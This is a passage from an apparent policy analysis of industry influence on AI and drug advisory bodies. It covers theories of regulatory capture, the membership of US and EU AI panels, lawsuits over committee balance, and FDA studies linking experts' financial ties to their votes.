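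The answers fit some theories of capture better than others. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern, and two of them doubted that it applied. Most interviewees worried instead about weak rules or none, as in corrosive capture. Only one mentioned information overload, which is central to Wagner's theory, while nine described companies withholding or selecting information. Nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described among bank regulators.

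Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. Carpenter and Moss's test would also be hard to apply, because interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but interviewees agreed little on the rest.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but that count does not show that it works better than advocacy or accounts for more of what governments do. The researchers chose interviewees partly through their own contacts and showed them a list that included agenda-setting, and people may pick something from a list that they would not have raised themselves. Many of the interviewees work for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention, and people who read the same news reports can agree without having separate evidence.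 Still, two of them had seen lobbying from inside Congress, and interviews may be the only way to learn about some corporate influence, since most of it happens in private. The study is nearly three years old, and the researchers warned that the pattern could change once governments passed AI rules.

### Attempts to measure influence

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of influence in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract each comment's citations and checked samples by hand. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.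 The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through the information in public comments alone.

Their result counts against the simple claim that companies overwhelm officials with studies. It is a weaker test of Wagner's theory, because they held length constant and length is part of what worries her. A company can also overwhelm an agency with technical claims that cite nothing. Public comments are also only one channel of influence, and Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

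They also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as earlier research on public health comments had found, but the difference was not reliable. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. In an exploratory check of cited research, 64 per cent of businesses' references to their own work were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

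Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles published around large international AI events for signs of corporate influence on policy. According to the University of Edinburgh, they identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and likened the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can document what companies did, but they rarely show what officials would have decided otherwise, so the study is better evidence that companies tried to influence policy than that they succeeded. It also counts much more as capture than Carpenter and Moss would, which probably explains part of the disagreement with Tran and colleagues.

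Companies do not always want the same thing. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed submissions on the AI Action Plan and found that companies broadly supported light regulation, but that the private sector was "far from monolithic". A committee with three AI companies may therefore have three industry positions to choose from. Anyone who alleges that the industry captured the committee should say which companies got what they wanted.

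### How to observe independence

Independence is a body's ability to choose questions, obtain evidence and publish findings against the wishes of its funders, its partners and the authority that convened it. Fixed terms of office and a secure budget are reasons to expect independence, but the best evidence is what a body has done under pressure. Examples include taking up a question that a partner wanted left alone, obtaining evidence that someone was reluctant to give, and publishing a finding that hurt a funder or the body's own government.

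By these tests, the cyber board was more independent of Microsoft than of the Department of Homeland Security. It criticised Microsoft and pressed the company into a public correction, but department officials chose the board's subjects. Calling the board simply "independent" or "captured" would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to ask whom a body is independent of, and in which decisions.

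A new body's record can mislead, because it may have published nothing unwelcome only because it has not yet found anything unwelcome. Older bodies, such as the Health Effects Institute, which government and industry fund jointly, give researchers a longer record to examine. It also matters how much a report harms the body's funders. A report that criticises one company may please its rivals, as Microsoft's president suspected, and a body that regularly criticises small firms may never have upset the large ones that pay for it. The most informative cases are those in which a body stood to lose money, access or its own existence by publishing.

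### When the industry's answer is right

Kwak recounts a credit card dispute that shows how differently the theories treat a regulator's decision that an industry likes. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that defined late fees as a form of interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business because the rules were favourable. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed the bank. In 1996 the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

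A joint risk body that declares a company's product safe is in much the same position as the regulator. Even if the regulator read the law correctly, Stigler's method would point to capture because the banks gained. Carpenter and Moss would disagree. If Congress's statute is the measure of the public interest, a regulator that reads it correctly has not departed from the public interest, however hard the banks lobbied.

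Wagner's theory would apply only if the banks' submissions had driven out everyone else's. When the same regulator proposed broader rules in 2003 to override state laws, it received more than 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of it. Opponents had clearly not dropped out, so information capture seems a poor explanation of that decision.

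Kwak's theory is the hardest to rule out. An official who sees herself as a guardian of efficient markets is more likely to believe that late fees lower the cost of credit for everyone else, and she may be right. Kwak acknowledges that the regulator could have reached its view of late fees by reading the statute, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether the policy served the public.

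The tests of independence can't show whether the regulator was independent here, because its answer did not hurt the banks. A body that always sides with industry will be right whenever industry is right. To tell it apart from an honest one, a researcher has to look at cases where the evidence went against the companies and see whether the body still sided with them.

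## Who chooses the members

One extra industry seat on a ten-member panel changed the top risk in the hypothetical ranking of risks A, B and C. The convening authority normally decides who gets that seat. Outsiders can suggest names and complain about the choice, but they rarely change it.

### Nomination, vetting and removal

An American agency seeking advisory committee members usually publishes a call for nominations. Experts put themselves forward, and trade associations, universities and campaign groups suggest others. Career staff compare the candidates with the skills the committee needs, and ethics officials review the finances of those who would serve as experts. The agency head or another political appointee then chooses the members. The president chooses the members of most presidential committees, and nobody has to publish the names of the candidates who were not chosen.

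Political appointees can also skip steps. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were supposed to write down which committee candidates they preferred and why, so that there would be a record if an agency head overruled them. In 2019 GAO found that the agency had not done this for two of its main scientific committees in the 2018 fiscal year. Ethics officials had also failed to sign about 23 per cent of the financial disclosure forms that GAO checked, so nobody could show that the officials had reviewed those forms.

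Whoever appoints committee members can generally dismiss them too, and few members have any protection against this. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its committees with one memo in January 2025. Since President Trump returned to office, his administration has dismissed hundreds of the experts who advise the government on research, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026). An academic who is dismissed probably loses more influence than a company does, because the company still has its lobbyists.

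### Suing over balance

People who think a committee breaks FACA's balance rule can sue, but they usually lose. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a panel of business executives whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. Groups representing people on food aid argued that the panel needed a member to speak for those people. The court disagreed because the panel's job was to apply business methods to public spending, which executives could do. An official can therefore justify choosing members from a limited range of backgrounds by defining the committee's task narrowly.

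In 1989 the same court heard a complaint from consumer advocates that food companies had seats on a committee on the microbiology of food and they did not. The three judges each wrote an opinion. One thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought courts should not decide the question, and only the third would have ruled for the consumers. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a similar claim from public health groups that wanted to be represented on trade committees. It held that the law gave judges no meaningful standard for deciding which interests deserved a seat.

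Plaintiffs sometimes win. In October 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that a policing commission set up by Attorney General William Barr broke the balance rule because every member came from law enforcement. But the commission had nearly finished its work by then. Bates later let the government publish the report as long as it included a notice of the violation. He could not order the commission to go back and consider questions that a civil rights lawyer or public defender might have raised at the start.

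### Red lines in Brussels

European officials have as much freedom as American ones in choosing members. In 2018 the European Commission held an open call and picked 52 people for its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which it asked to write ethics guidelines. Some worked for companies such as Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, and others came from universities or groups such as Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, counted only four ethicists among the 52.

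Metzinger described the drafting in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed to rule out lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä asked him whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members, along with others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", though he also thought it was the best text of its kind in the world.

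The group's own publications give a milder picture. In its December 2018 draft, the group said that its members disagreed about how serious the listed concerns were, and it asked for comments. It described the final guidelines as a voluntary supplement to law, and in them it supported the European Parliament's call for action on autonomous weapons. In a second report, published in June 2019, the same 52 members urged governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals by AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring.

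Metzinger's first-hand account of companies pushing to soften a text is better evidence of influence than a count of seats. But it comes from one disappointed member, and he did not blame industry alone. Bergmann, one of the two people who drafted the red lines, worked for a company, which also complicates the story. The companies seem to have changed the guidelines but not what European lawmakers did later, at least on social scoring.

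### Drones and closed task groups

The committee that votes on a recommendation may not write it. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a Drone Advisory Committee in 2016, chaired by Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich. Amazon and the Chinese drone maker DJI had seats, as did the mayor of San Francisco and the head of the main pilots' union. RTCA, a non-profit that ran the committee for the agency, formed smaller task groups to draft advice. One dealt with how much say states and cities should have over low-flying drones. A manufacturer would usually prefer one national rule, while a mayor may want to keep drones away from schools.

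The task groups met in private. In October 2017 The Washington Post reported on disputes inside them, including one over the confidentiality terms that participants had to accept. Such terms are familiar to companies but awkward for a city official, who may need to consult colleagues and may have to release records under state law. A panel can therefore look balanced even though its rules for taking part suit some members better than others. The aviation agency took over running the committee in 2018.

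The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, sued for the task groups' papers that year. It complained that the committee had identified privacy as a public concern and then done nothing about it. A district judge ruled in 2019 that FACA's rules on open records did not apply to the task groups, and in 2021 the appeals court in Washington agreed that the committee need not release papers it had never received. Without the papers, outsiders can't tell whether anyone in a task group proposed studying privacy and met resistance, or whether no one raised it. The agency had not made privacy one of the task groups' subjects, so the omission may have been the government's choice as much as industry's.

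### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress took a different approach in 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Leaders of congressional committees, from both parties, appointed 12 of the 15 members, the defence secretary appointed two and the commerce secretary one, so no single official could fill the commission with allies.

The commission still had close ties to the industry. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company when the commission began and owned a large stake in the company. Other members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud division. All four companies sold cloud computing to the government or wanted to. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI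 start-ups while chairing the commission, but found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule.

EPIC sued in 2019 after the commission refused to open its records and meetings. The government first argued that the commission was not an agency and so fell outside freedom-of-information law. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this in December 2019. The government then argued that an agency cannot also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that too in June 2020 and ruled that the commission also had to follow FACA and hold open meetings. By then it had been meeting in private for more than a year and had published an interim report.

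The commission's final report, in March 2021, called for a large increase in federal spending on AI and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The spending would have benefited several members' companies, but a panel with no financial stake in the industry might well have given much the same advice, since Congress had asked how to keep America ahead in AI for the sake of national security. The rulings did not change the commission's membership, but they gave outsiders a way to watch the members with commercial interests, about nine months before the end.

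### Barring grant holders from the EPA's committees

Governments can also change a panel by deciding which conflicts of interest disqualify someone from serving. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA, issued a directive that barred current holders of the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He argued that scientists who depended on the agency for money could not give it independent advice, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years. The directive exempted state, local and tribal governments, and it placed no similar bar on scientists who worked for companies the agency regulates.

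Pruitt had a point that a grant is a financial tie, but the agency had previously let grant holders serve and kept them out of discussions of their own grants. Many of the country's leading researchers on air pollution or toxic chemicals have received EPA funding at some time, because few other bodies pay for that work. Excluding them removes much of the academic expertise, and consultants and company scientists are among the obvious replacements.

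GAO found that over roughly the first fourteen months of the administration, the share of academics fell by 27 percentage points on the agency's Science Advisory Board and by 45 points on its Board of Scientific Counselors. The directive did not cause all of the decline, because some terms had expired and Pruitt had declined to renew them before he issued it.

Scientists and campaign groups sued in several courts. In February 2020 Judge Denise Cote in New York held that the agency had given no adequate reason for abandoning its old practice, and she later struck the directive down. In March the appeals court in Boston rejected the agency's claim that judges could not review such a policy under FACA's balance rule. In April the appeals court in Washington found that the agency had ignored the federal ethics office's earlier view that grant holders could serve. The agency did not appeal Cote's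 decision.

Unlike the consumer groups of 1989, the plaintiffs in these cases could challenge a written policy for which the agency had to give reasons. If Pruitt had picked fewer academics one by one, without announcing a rule, the plaintiffs would have had much less to argue about in court.

After the ruling, in March 2021, President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and on the committee that advises on air quality, more than 40 people, and began choosing new members. Stanley Young, a statistician who had lost his seat, sued on the ground that the new panels lacked industry representatives. In 2022 McFadden, the judge in the Schmidt case, refused to block the panels. The second Trump administration dismissed the members of both in January 2025.

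### Two American AI panels

Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, named 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined, and Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board, that set out what cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each do. The board ended two months later, when the new administration dismissed the department's advisers and Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the board.

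Trump's main outside panel on technology is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Every recent president has had such a panel, and Trump's order of January 2025 revoked Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, the president appoints the outside members, who must have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", and two of his own advisers co-chair the Council. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), the White House promised scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government.

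The Council's membership was not made public for more than a year. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, complained in a letter that she could find no recent public record of its membership or progress. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) gave the first 13 names on 25 March 2026. It lists no affiliations, but *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) does. The table sorts these members beside those of the Homeland Security board, leaving out the officials who chaired each panel.

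| Main affiliation | Homeland Security board, 2024 | President's Council, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, chip, internet and AI companies | 10 | 7 (Brin, Catz, Dell, Ellison, Huang, Su, Zuckerberg) |
| Venture capital | 0 | 1 (Andreessen) |
| Other companies | 3 | 4 (DeWitte, Ehrsam, Friedberg, Mumgaard) |
| Universities | 1 | 1 (Martinis) |
| Civil rights groups, think tanks and other non-profits | 5 | 0 |
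| Federal, state and city government | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 13 |

Companies and investors therefore had 13 of 22 seats on Biden's board and 12 of 13 on Trump's Council, counting people who had recently left a company. The Council may have up to 24 members, including its two co-chairs, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more members. If all nine remaining seats went to academics and campaigners, business would still have half the seats.

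Earlier councils looked different. Taylor found that eight of the 15 people who served during Trump's first term were university scientists. FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from a federation of behavioural science associations, reported worries that the new Council would put technological interests ahead of scientific ones, and added that Trump's first council had also favoured industry. Taylor's count does little to support that comparison. Several of the new members are among Trump's biggest political supporters in the technology business, according to a *Science* article quoted in SEJ's *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*. If the Council later seems too friendly to AI companies, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the industry or the president was responsible.

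The Council's subject changed after its members were in place. In March the White House said the Council would focus on what new technologies meant for American workers. On 15 October a White House task force on AI asked it for a report on AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The list does not include jobs, and going by Taylor's descriptions, nobody on the March roster works mainly on biosecurity. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) reports that the task force consists of officials, is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The government therefore chose the risks that a panel made up mostly of business people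 will assess.

The report had not appeared by early December 2026. AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026) listed the Council's first meeting for 6 November, but the administration cancelled it. According to Sunil's *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (2026), a website briefly gave 13 November as the new date before officials withdrew it. The White House did not explain the cancellation, and no new date was publicly known, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026). Rowe's *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (2026) pointed to the Democrats' victories in that week's midterm elections, though the timing alone doesn't show that the elections caused the cancellation. The task force has 120 days for its own work, which would end around 12 February 2027 if counted from its October meeting.

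### Knowledge and compliance

Officials who give companies seats usually say they do so because company people understand the technology and because companies are more likely to follow advice they helped write.

The argument from knowledge is a good one for AI, because companies do much of the leading research. Horvitz and Moore were respected computer scientists before they joined Schmidt's commission, and Bergmann's training presumably helped when he and Metzinger had to describe the systems they wanted to forbid. Three members of the President's Council, Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to its *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

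There is a case for appointing engineers and research directors more often than chief executives. A chief executive has to ask someone else in the company how often a safety test fails, and the Council could ask that person directly. Of the seven industry members in Trump's first term, Taylor counted five heads of research or chief technology officers and two chief executives. Almost all of the new members are current or former chief executives.

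A better reason to pick chief executives is that they can commit their companies to comply, but the cases offer little evidence that picking them leads to compliance. The Homeland Security board included the heads of the leading AI developers, but it ended before anyone could tell whether they followed its framework. Microsoft promised to carry out every recommendation of the Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report, although none of the members who worked on that report came from Microsoft. In the European group, companies helped to write the guidelines and, by Metzinger's account, made them easier to comply with, so a high rate of compliance would have shown little.

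A company can also make promises without a seat on the Council. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that on 3 December 2026 the White House task force met representatives of six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has anyone on the Council's March roster.

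Meta and Nvidia are in a more awkward position because their chief executives sit on the panel that has to report on model control and accountability while their companies are setting up the controls. The Cyber Safety Review Board's recusal rule also covered competitors' products. If the Council applied that rule to AI as a whole, the seven members from computing, chip and internet companies would probably have to recuse themselves, and Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, might have to as well. That would leave the heads of two nuclear power companies, an agricultural technology entrepreneur, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange and a physicist to write the report.

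## Whether members with industry ties judge differently

A recusal rule that could remove most of the President's Council is justified only if people with industry ties judge differently from people without them. The best evidence comes from the drug committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These panels of outside experts advise the agency on matters such as whether to approve a drug, and they vote in public. Each vote usually concerns one product from one company, known as the sponsor, so it is clear which outcome would favor the company. Members must disclose their financial interests to the agency, and some of that information becomes public, so researchers can match thousands of votes with the ties of the people who cast them.

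Most voting members are experts whose ties are consulting fees, shares, research grants and the like. A committee may also include an industry representative, who has no vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The research therefore compares experts with and without ties, and provides much less evidence about company executives.

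### The painkiller vote of 2005

In February 2005, two FDA committees held a three-day joint meeting to review Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra, prescription painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Merck had taken Vioxx off the market the previous September, as Lenzer reported in *FDA advisers warn* (2005). All 32 panel members agreed that the drugs raised the risk of cardiovascular problems, according to MDedge's *FDA Now Reviewing Panel's Nod COX-2s Celecoxib*, but they disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to sell them.

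A week later The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 panel members had worked for Merck, for Pfizer or for Novartis, which wanted to sell a similar drug. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, had found the ties in medical journals and other public records. The table combines the panel's votes with CSPI's recount. The votes come from California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market*, and the recount comes from its *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

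| Drug and maker | Whole panel, for and against sale | Ten members with ties | Other 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex (Pfizer) | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra (Pfizer) | 17–13, 2 abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, 2 abstentions |
| Vioxx (Merck) | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the votes of the ten members with industry ties, the panel would have opposed the sale of both Bextra and Vioxx. The FDA replied that it had screened every member under its usual ethics guidelines, NZ Herald reported. In April, despite the panel's vote, the agency asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra. Merck never brought Vioxx back.

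The gap between the two groups is large, but money is only one possible reason for it. A specialist in severe arthritis may value these drugs because nothing else helps some of her patients, and drug companies may want to hire her for her expertise. The gap also comes from a single meeting, which became famous because the recount was striking. To find out whether it was typical, researchers had to look at meetings that nobody had picked for their results.

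### A weak link across 221 meetings

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the 221 drug committee meetings they could find from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Members withdrew or had to stay away in only about 1 per cent of cases.

Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular product. The researchers recounted these votes without the members who had conflicts. Among meetings where someone had a tie to the sponsor or a competitor, the result became less favourable to the drug in 31 and more favourable in eight. The majority did not switch sides in any of these meetings. The painkiller meeting fell outside the study's dates, and the researchers would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had classed it as a general meeting.

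In individual votes, members with any tie were about 10 per cent more likely than their colleagues to support the drug. The link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor, who were 20 per cent more likely to support it. If members were simply voting for their own financial interests, one would expect those with ties to a competitor to be less likely to support the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie of either kind might reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry, which resembles Kwak's idea of cultural capture. The FDA might also have screened out the people with the most serious ties to sponsors.

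The researchers had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the sponsor itself. Their estimate was compatible with anything from a large bias against the sponsor to a moderate bias in its favour, so it is not evidence that such ties are harmless. Lurie later joined CSPI, and in testimony to the FDA for CSPI (2024) he called the relationship he had found "small" and urged the agency to keep holding votes.

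### What an odds ratio of 4.97 means

In a much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors, and reported differences in voting as odds ratios.

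The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a member with an 80 per cent chance of supporting a drug has odds of 4. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. In the Vioxx vote, the members with ties had odds of 9 (nine votes to one) and the others had odds of 0.57 (eight to fourteen), so the odds ratio was almost 16.

Pham-Kanter found that members with ties to the sponsor alone had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had no ties. For those who served on advisory boards for the sponsor and for no competitor, the odds ratio was 4.97. If a member without ties has a 50 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor, odds 4.97 times as high give an 83 per cent chance (4.97 ÷ 5.97), which is higher but not five times as high. The increase in percentage points depends on the starting rate.

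| Chance that a member with no ties supports the sponsor | With ties to the sponsor only (odds ratio 1.49) | On the sponsor's advisory boards only (odds ratio 4.97) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 68% | 76% | 91% |

The last row uses the share of votes on new drugs that favoured approval between 2010 and 2021, from *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). That share is based on committee majorities, so it is only a rough guide to how one member would vote.

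If one member of a twelve-person committee becomes 83 per cent likely to vote yes instead of 50 per cent, the expected number of yes votes rises by a third of a vote. That would matter in a close vote, such as the one on Vioxx, but not in most others. This helps to explain how Lurie and colleagues could find no changed outcomes even if some members were strongly biased.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16 for supporting the sponsor, which Pham-Kanter could not distinguish from no effect. Perhaps someone who takes money from several companies has little reason to favour one of them. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that members who received honoraria from both sides were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

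These estimates are imprecise. The plausible ranges, calculated from her significance levels by the standard method, are about 1.6 to 15 for the advisory-board figure, 1.0 to 2.1 for ties to the sponsor alone, and 0.8 to 1.8 for ties to both sides. The last two ranges overlap so much that the data only weakly support the idea that a competitor's money cancels out the effect of the sponsor's. The evidence that advisory-board members lean towards the sponsor is stronger, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

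Joseph Golec and James Cooper criticised her method of counting because meetings with as many as 17 votes weighed much more than meetings with one, and because many of the votes did not concern approval. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), they counted only decisions about whether a drug should be on the market or have a new use, and found almost no sign that conflicts affected votes. But this leaves out votes on matters such as what evidence should count, where bias could also help a sponsor. Their report came from an institute at George Mason University whose board included a Pfizer lawyer.

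### Why a broader measure gives the opposite answer

A later version of Golec and Cooper's work, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), went through peer review at an economics journal. It used two measures of conflict. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure, but less likely to under a broader one, and the second result was statistically significant.

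Both results can be true because the group with industry ties includes different members under each measure.

| Members | Number | Votes for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the sponsor alone | 10 | 8 |
| Ties to many companies | 40 | 20 |
| No ties | 50 | 30 |

Under a narrow measure, only the first ten people count as conflicted, and 80 per cent of them vote for approval, against 56 per cent of everyone else. Under a broad measure, the first fifty count, and 56 per cent of them vote for approval, against 60 per cent of members with no ties. The fifty include the ten members close to the sponsor, but the other forty, who work with many companies, outnumber them and vote for approval less often. Those forty might be tougher because they are more expert, since the best-known researchers tend to attract the most offers. Cooper and Golec found that members' expertise and other characteristics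 explained their votes better than financial ties did.

Other evidence supports only part of this explanation. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, also used a broad measure, built from disclosures in members' scientific papers and reports to the government. Advisers with industry ties published more and won more public research grants. Their model estimated that these advisers were more skilled, but also more likely to vote for a drug, not less. So the direction of the link depends on how researchers define a tie, and a claim that "conflicted experts" are harsher or softer means little without the definition. Kyle and Camara estimated that removing financial ties would change votes only slightly.

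A member can also judge differently without judging worse. Golec and Cooper tried to measure the quality of votes by comparing them with the FDA's final decisions. Members with conflicts were about 40 per cent less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve a drug. This is a poor test, because the FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of committee votes. Safety problems that emerge after approval would be a better test. Golec and Cooper summarise a study by Susan Moffitt, which found that drugs reviewed by a committee were less likely to have such problems, but that among those drugs, problems were more likely if members with conflicts had taken part.

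### What happened after Congress limited conflicts

In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers that let members with conflicts take part in meetings. By 2012 no more than 13 per cent of participants in a year could have a waiver. The FDA also halved the largest financial interest it would consider for a waiver, to $50,000. In Golec and Cooper's data, at least one member had a conflict at 70 to 90 per cent of meetings before 2008. The share fell to 29 per cent in 2008 and 3 per cent in 2010.

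Cooper and Golec found that votes in favour of drugs became more common, the opposite of what would be expected if ties had been the main reason for those votes. They also found that members' average expertise fell sharply, and warned that eliminating financial conflicts could make committees less expert and change their votes in unexpected ways.

It is hard to confirm that the limits caused the rise in favourable votes, because the FDA also changed its voting method as part of a reform that year. Members used to vote aloud, one after another, and now they all vote at once (Urfalino and Costa, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, 2010). Under the old method, a respected sceptic who spoke early might have swayed others. The drugs that came before the committees may also have changed. Still, the rise is the opposite of what one would expect if stricter conflict rules produced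 stricter committees.

Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but their use did not return to its earlier level. GAO reports that fewer than 4 per cent of meeting participants received waivers each year between the 2015 and 2024 fiscal years. Most of the votes that could reveal a bias among members with declared conflicts are therefore more than fifteen years old.

### Public speakers and patients' representatives

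The newest overview, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026), covers 18 studies of committees that met between 1997 and 2022. The evidence about members was mixed, and some studies found no significant link between ties and votes. The evidence about members of the public who speak at meetings was much more consistent. Those with financial conflicts were more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If half of the speakers without conflicts supported a drug, those ratios would mean that 75 to 86 per cent of speakers with conflicts did.

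Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support the drug, whether or not they have an industry tie. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports that Rand and colleagues found in 2025 that 82 per cent of speakers favoured approval, and that those who disclosed a conflict were 11 per cent more likely to do so. Those figures correspond to an odds ratio of only about 2. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, 99 per cent were in favour.

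A sponsor that pays for a patient to travel to a meeting will naturally choose one whom the drug has helped, so the committee hears from an unrepresentative group even if the patients are sincere. Paying for travel therefore does not show that companies buy these opinions. Speakers do not vote, but members hear them shortly before voting.

The committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who may have indirect ties to drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter, formerly Pham-Kanter, and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from a drug company that year. At 11 per cent, the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

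Representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting. The FDA may have known more than the public did, but its disclosure form covers such ties only in the "Other Involvements" section, which takes up about 2 per cent of the form. The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug-company donors in any year for which they could not find a donor list.

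They did not measure whether the ties affected votes. A representative may volunteer for a charity that gets a small part of its income from the sponsor and may not know about the donation. But the finding suggests that seat labels are an unreliable guide to a panel's balance, since a consumer representative can also have a link to the company.

### Who gets hired, and who writes the question

Industry ties aren't assigned at random, and a company may hire a doctor because she already thinks well of its drug. Researchers could learn more by following the same members before and after they began working for a company, though even then a change of mind might have led to the job. The FDA also excludes some people before a meeting, so the studies include only members who passed screening and can't show how the others would have voted.

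Why a member favours the sponsor may matter less to someone choosing a panel, because a member who does so out of conviction tilts the vote as much as one who does so for money. The reason matters more for remedies, because making a member sell her shares will not change her convictions.

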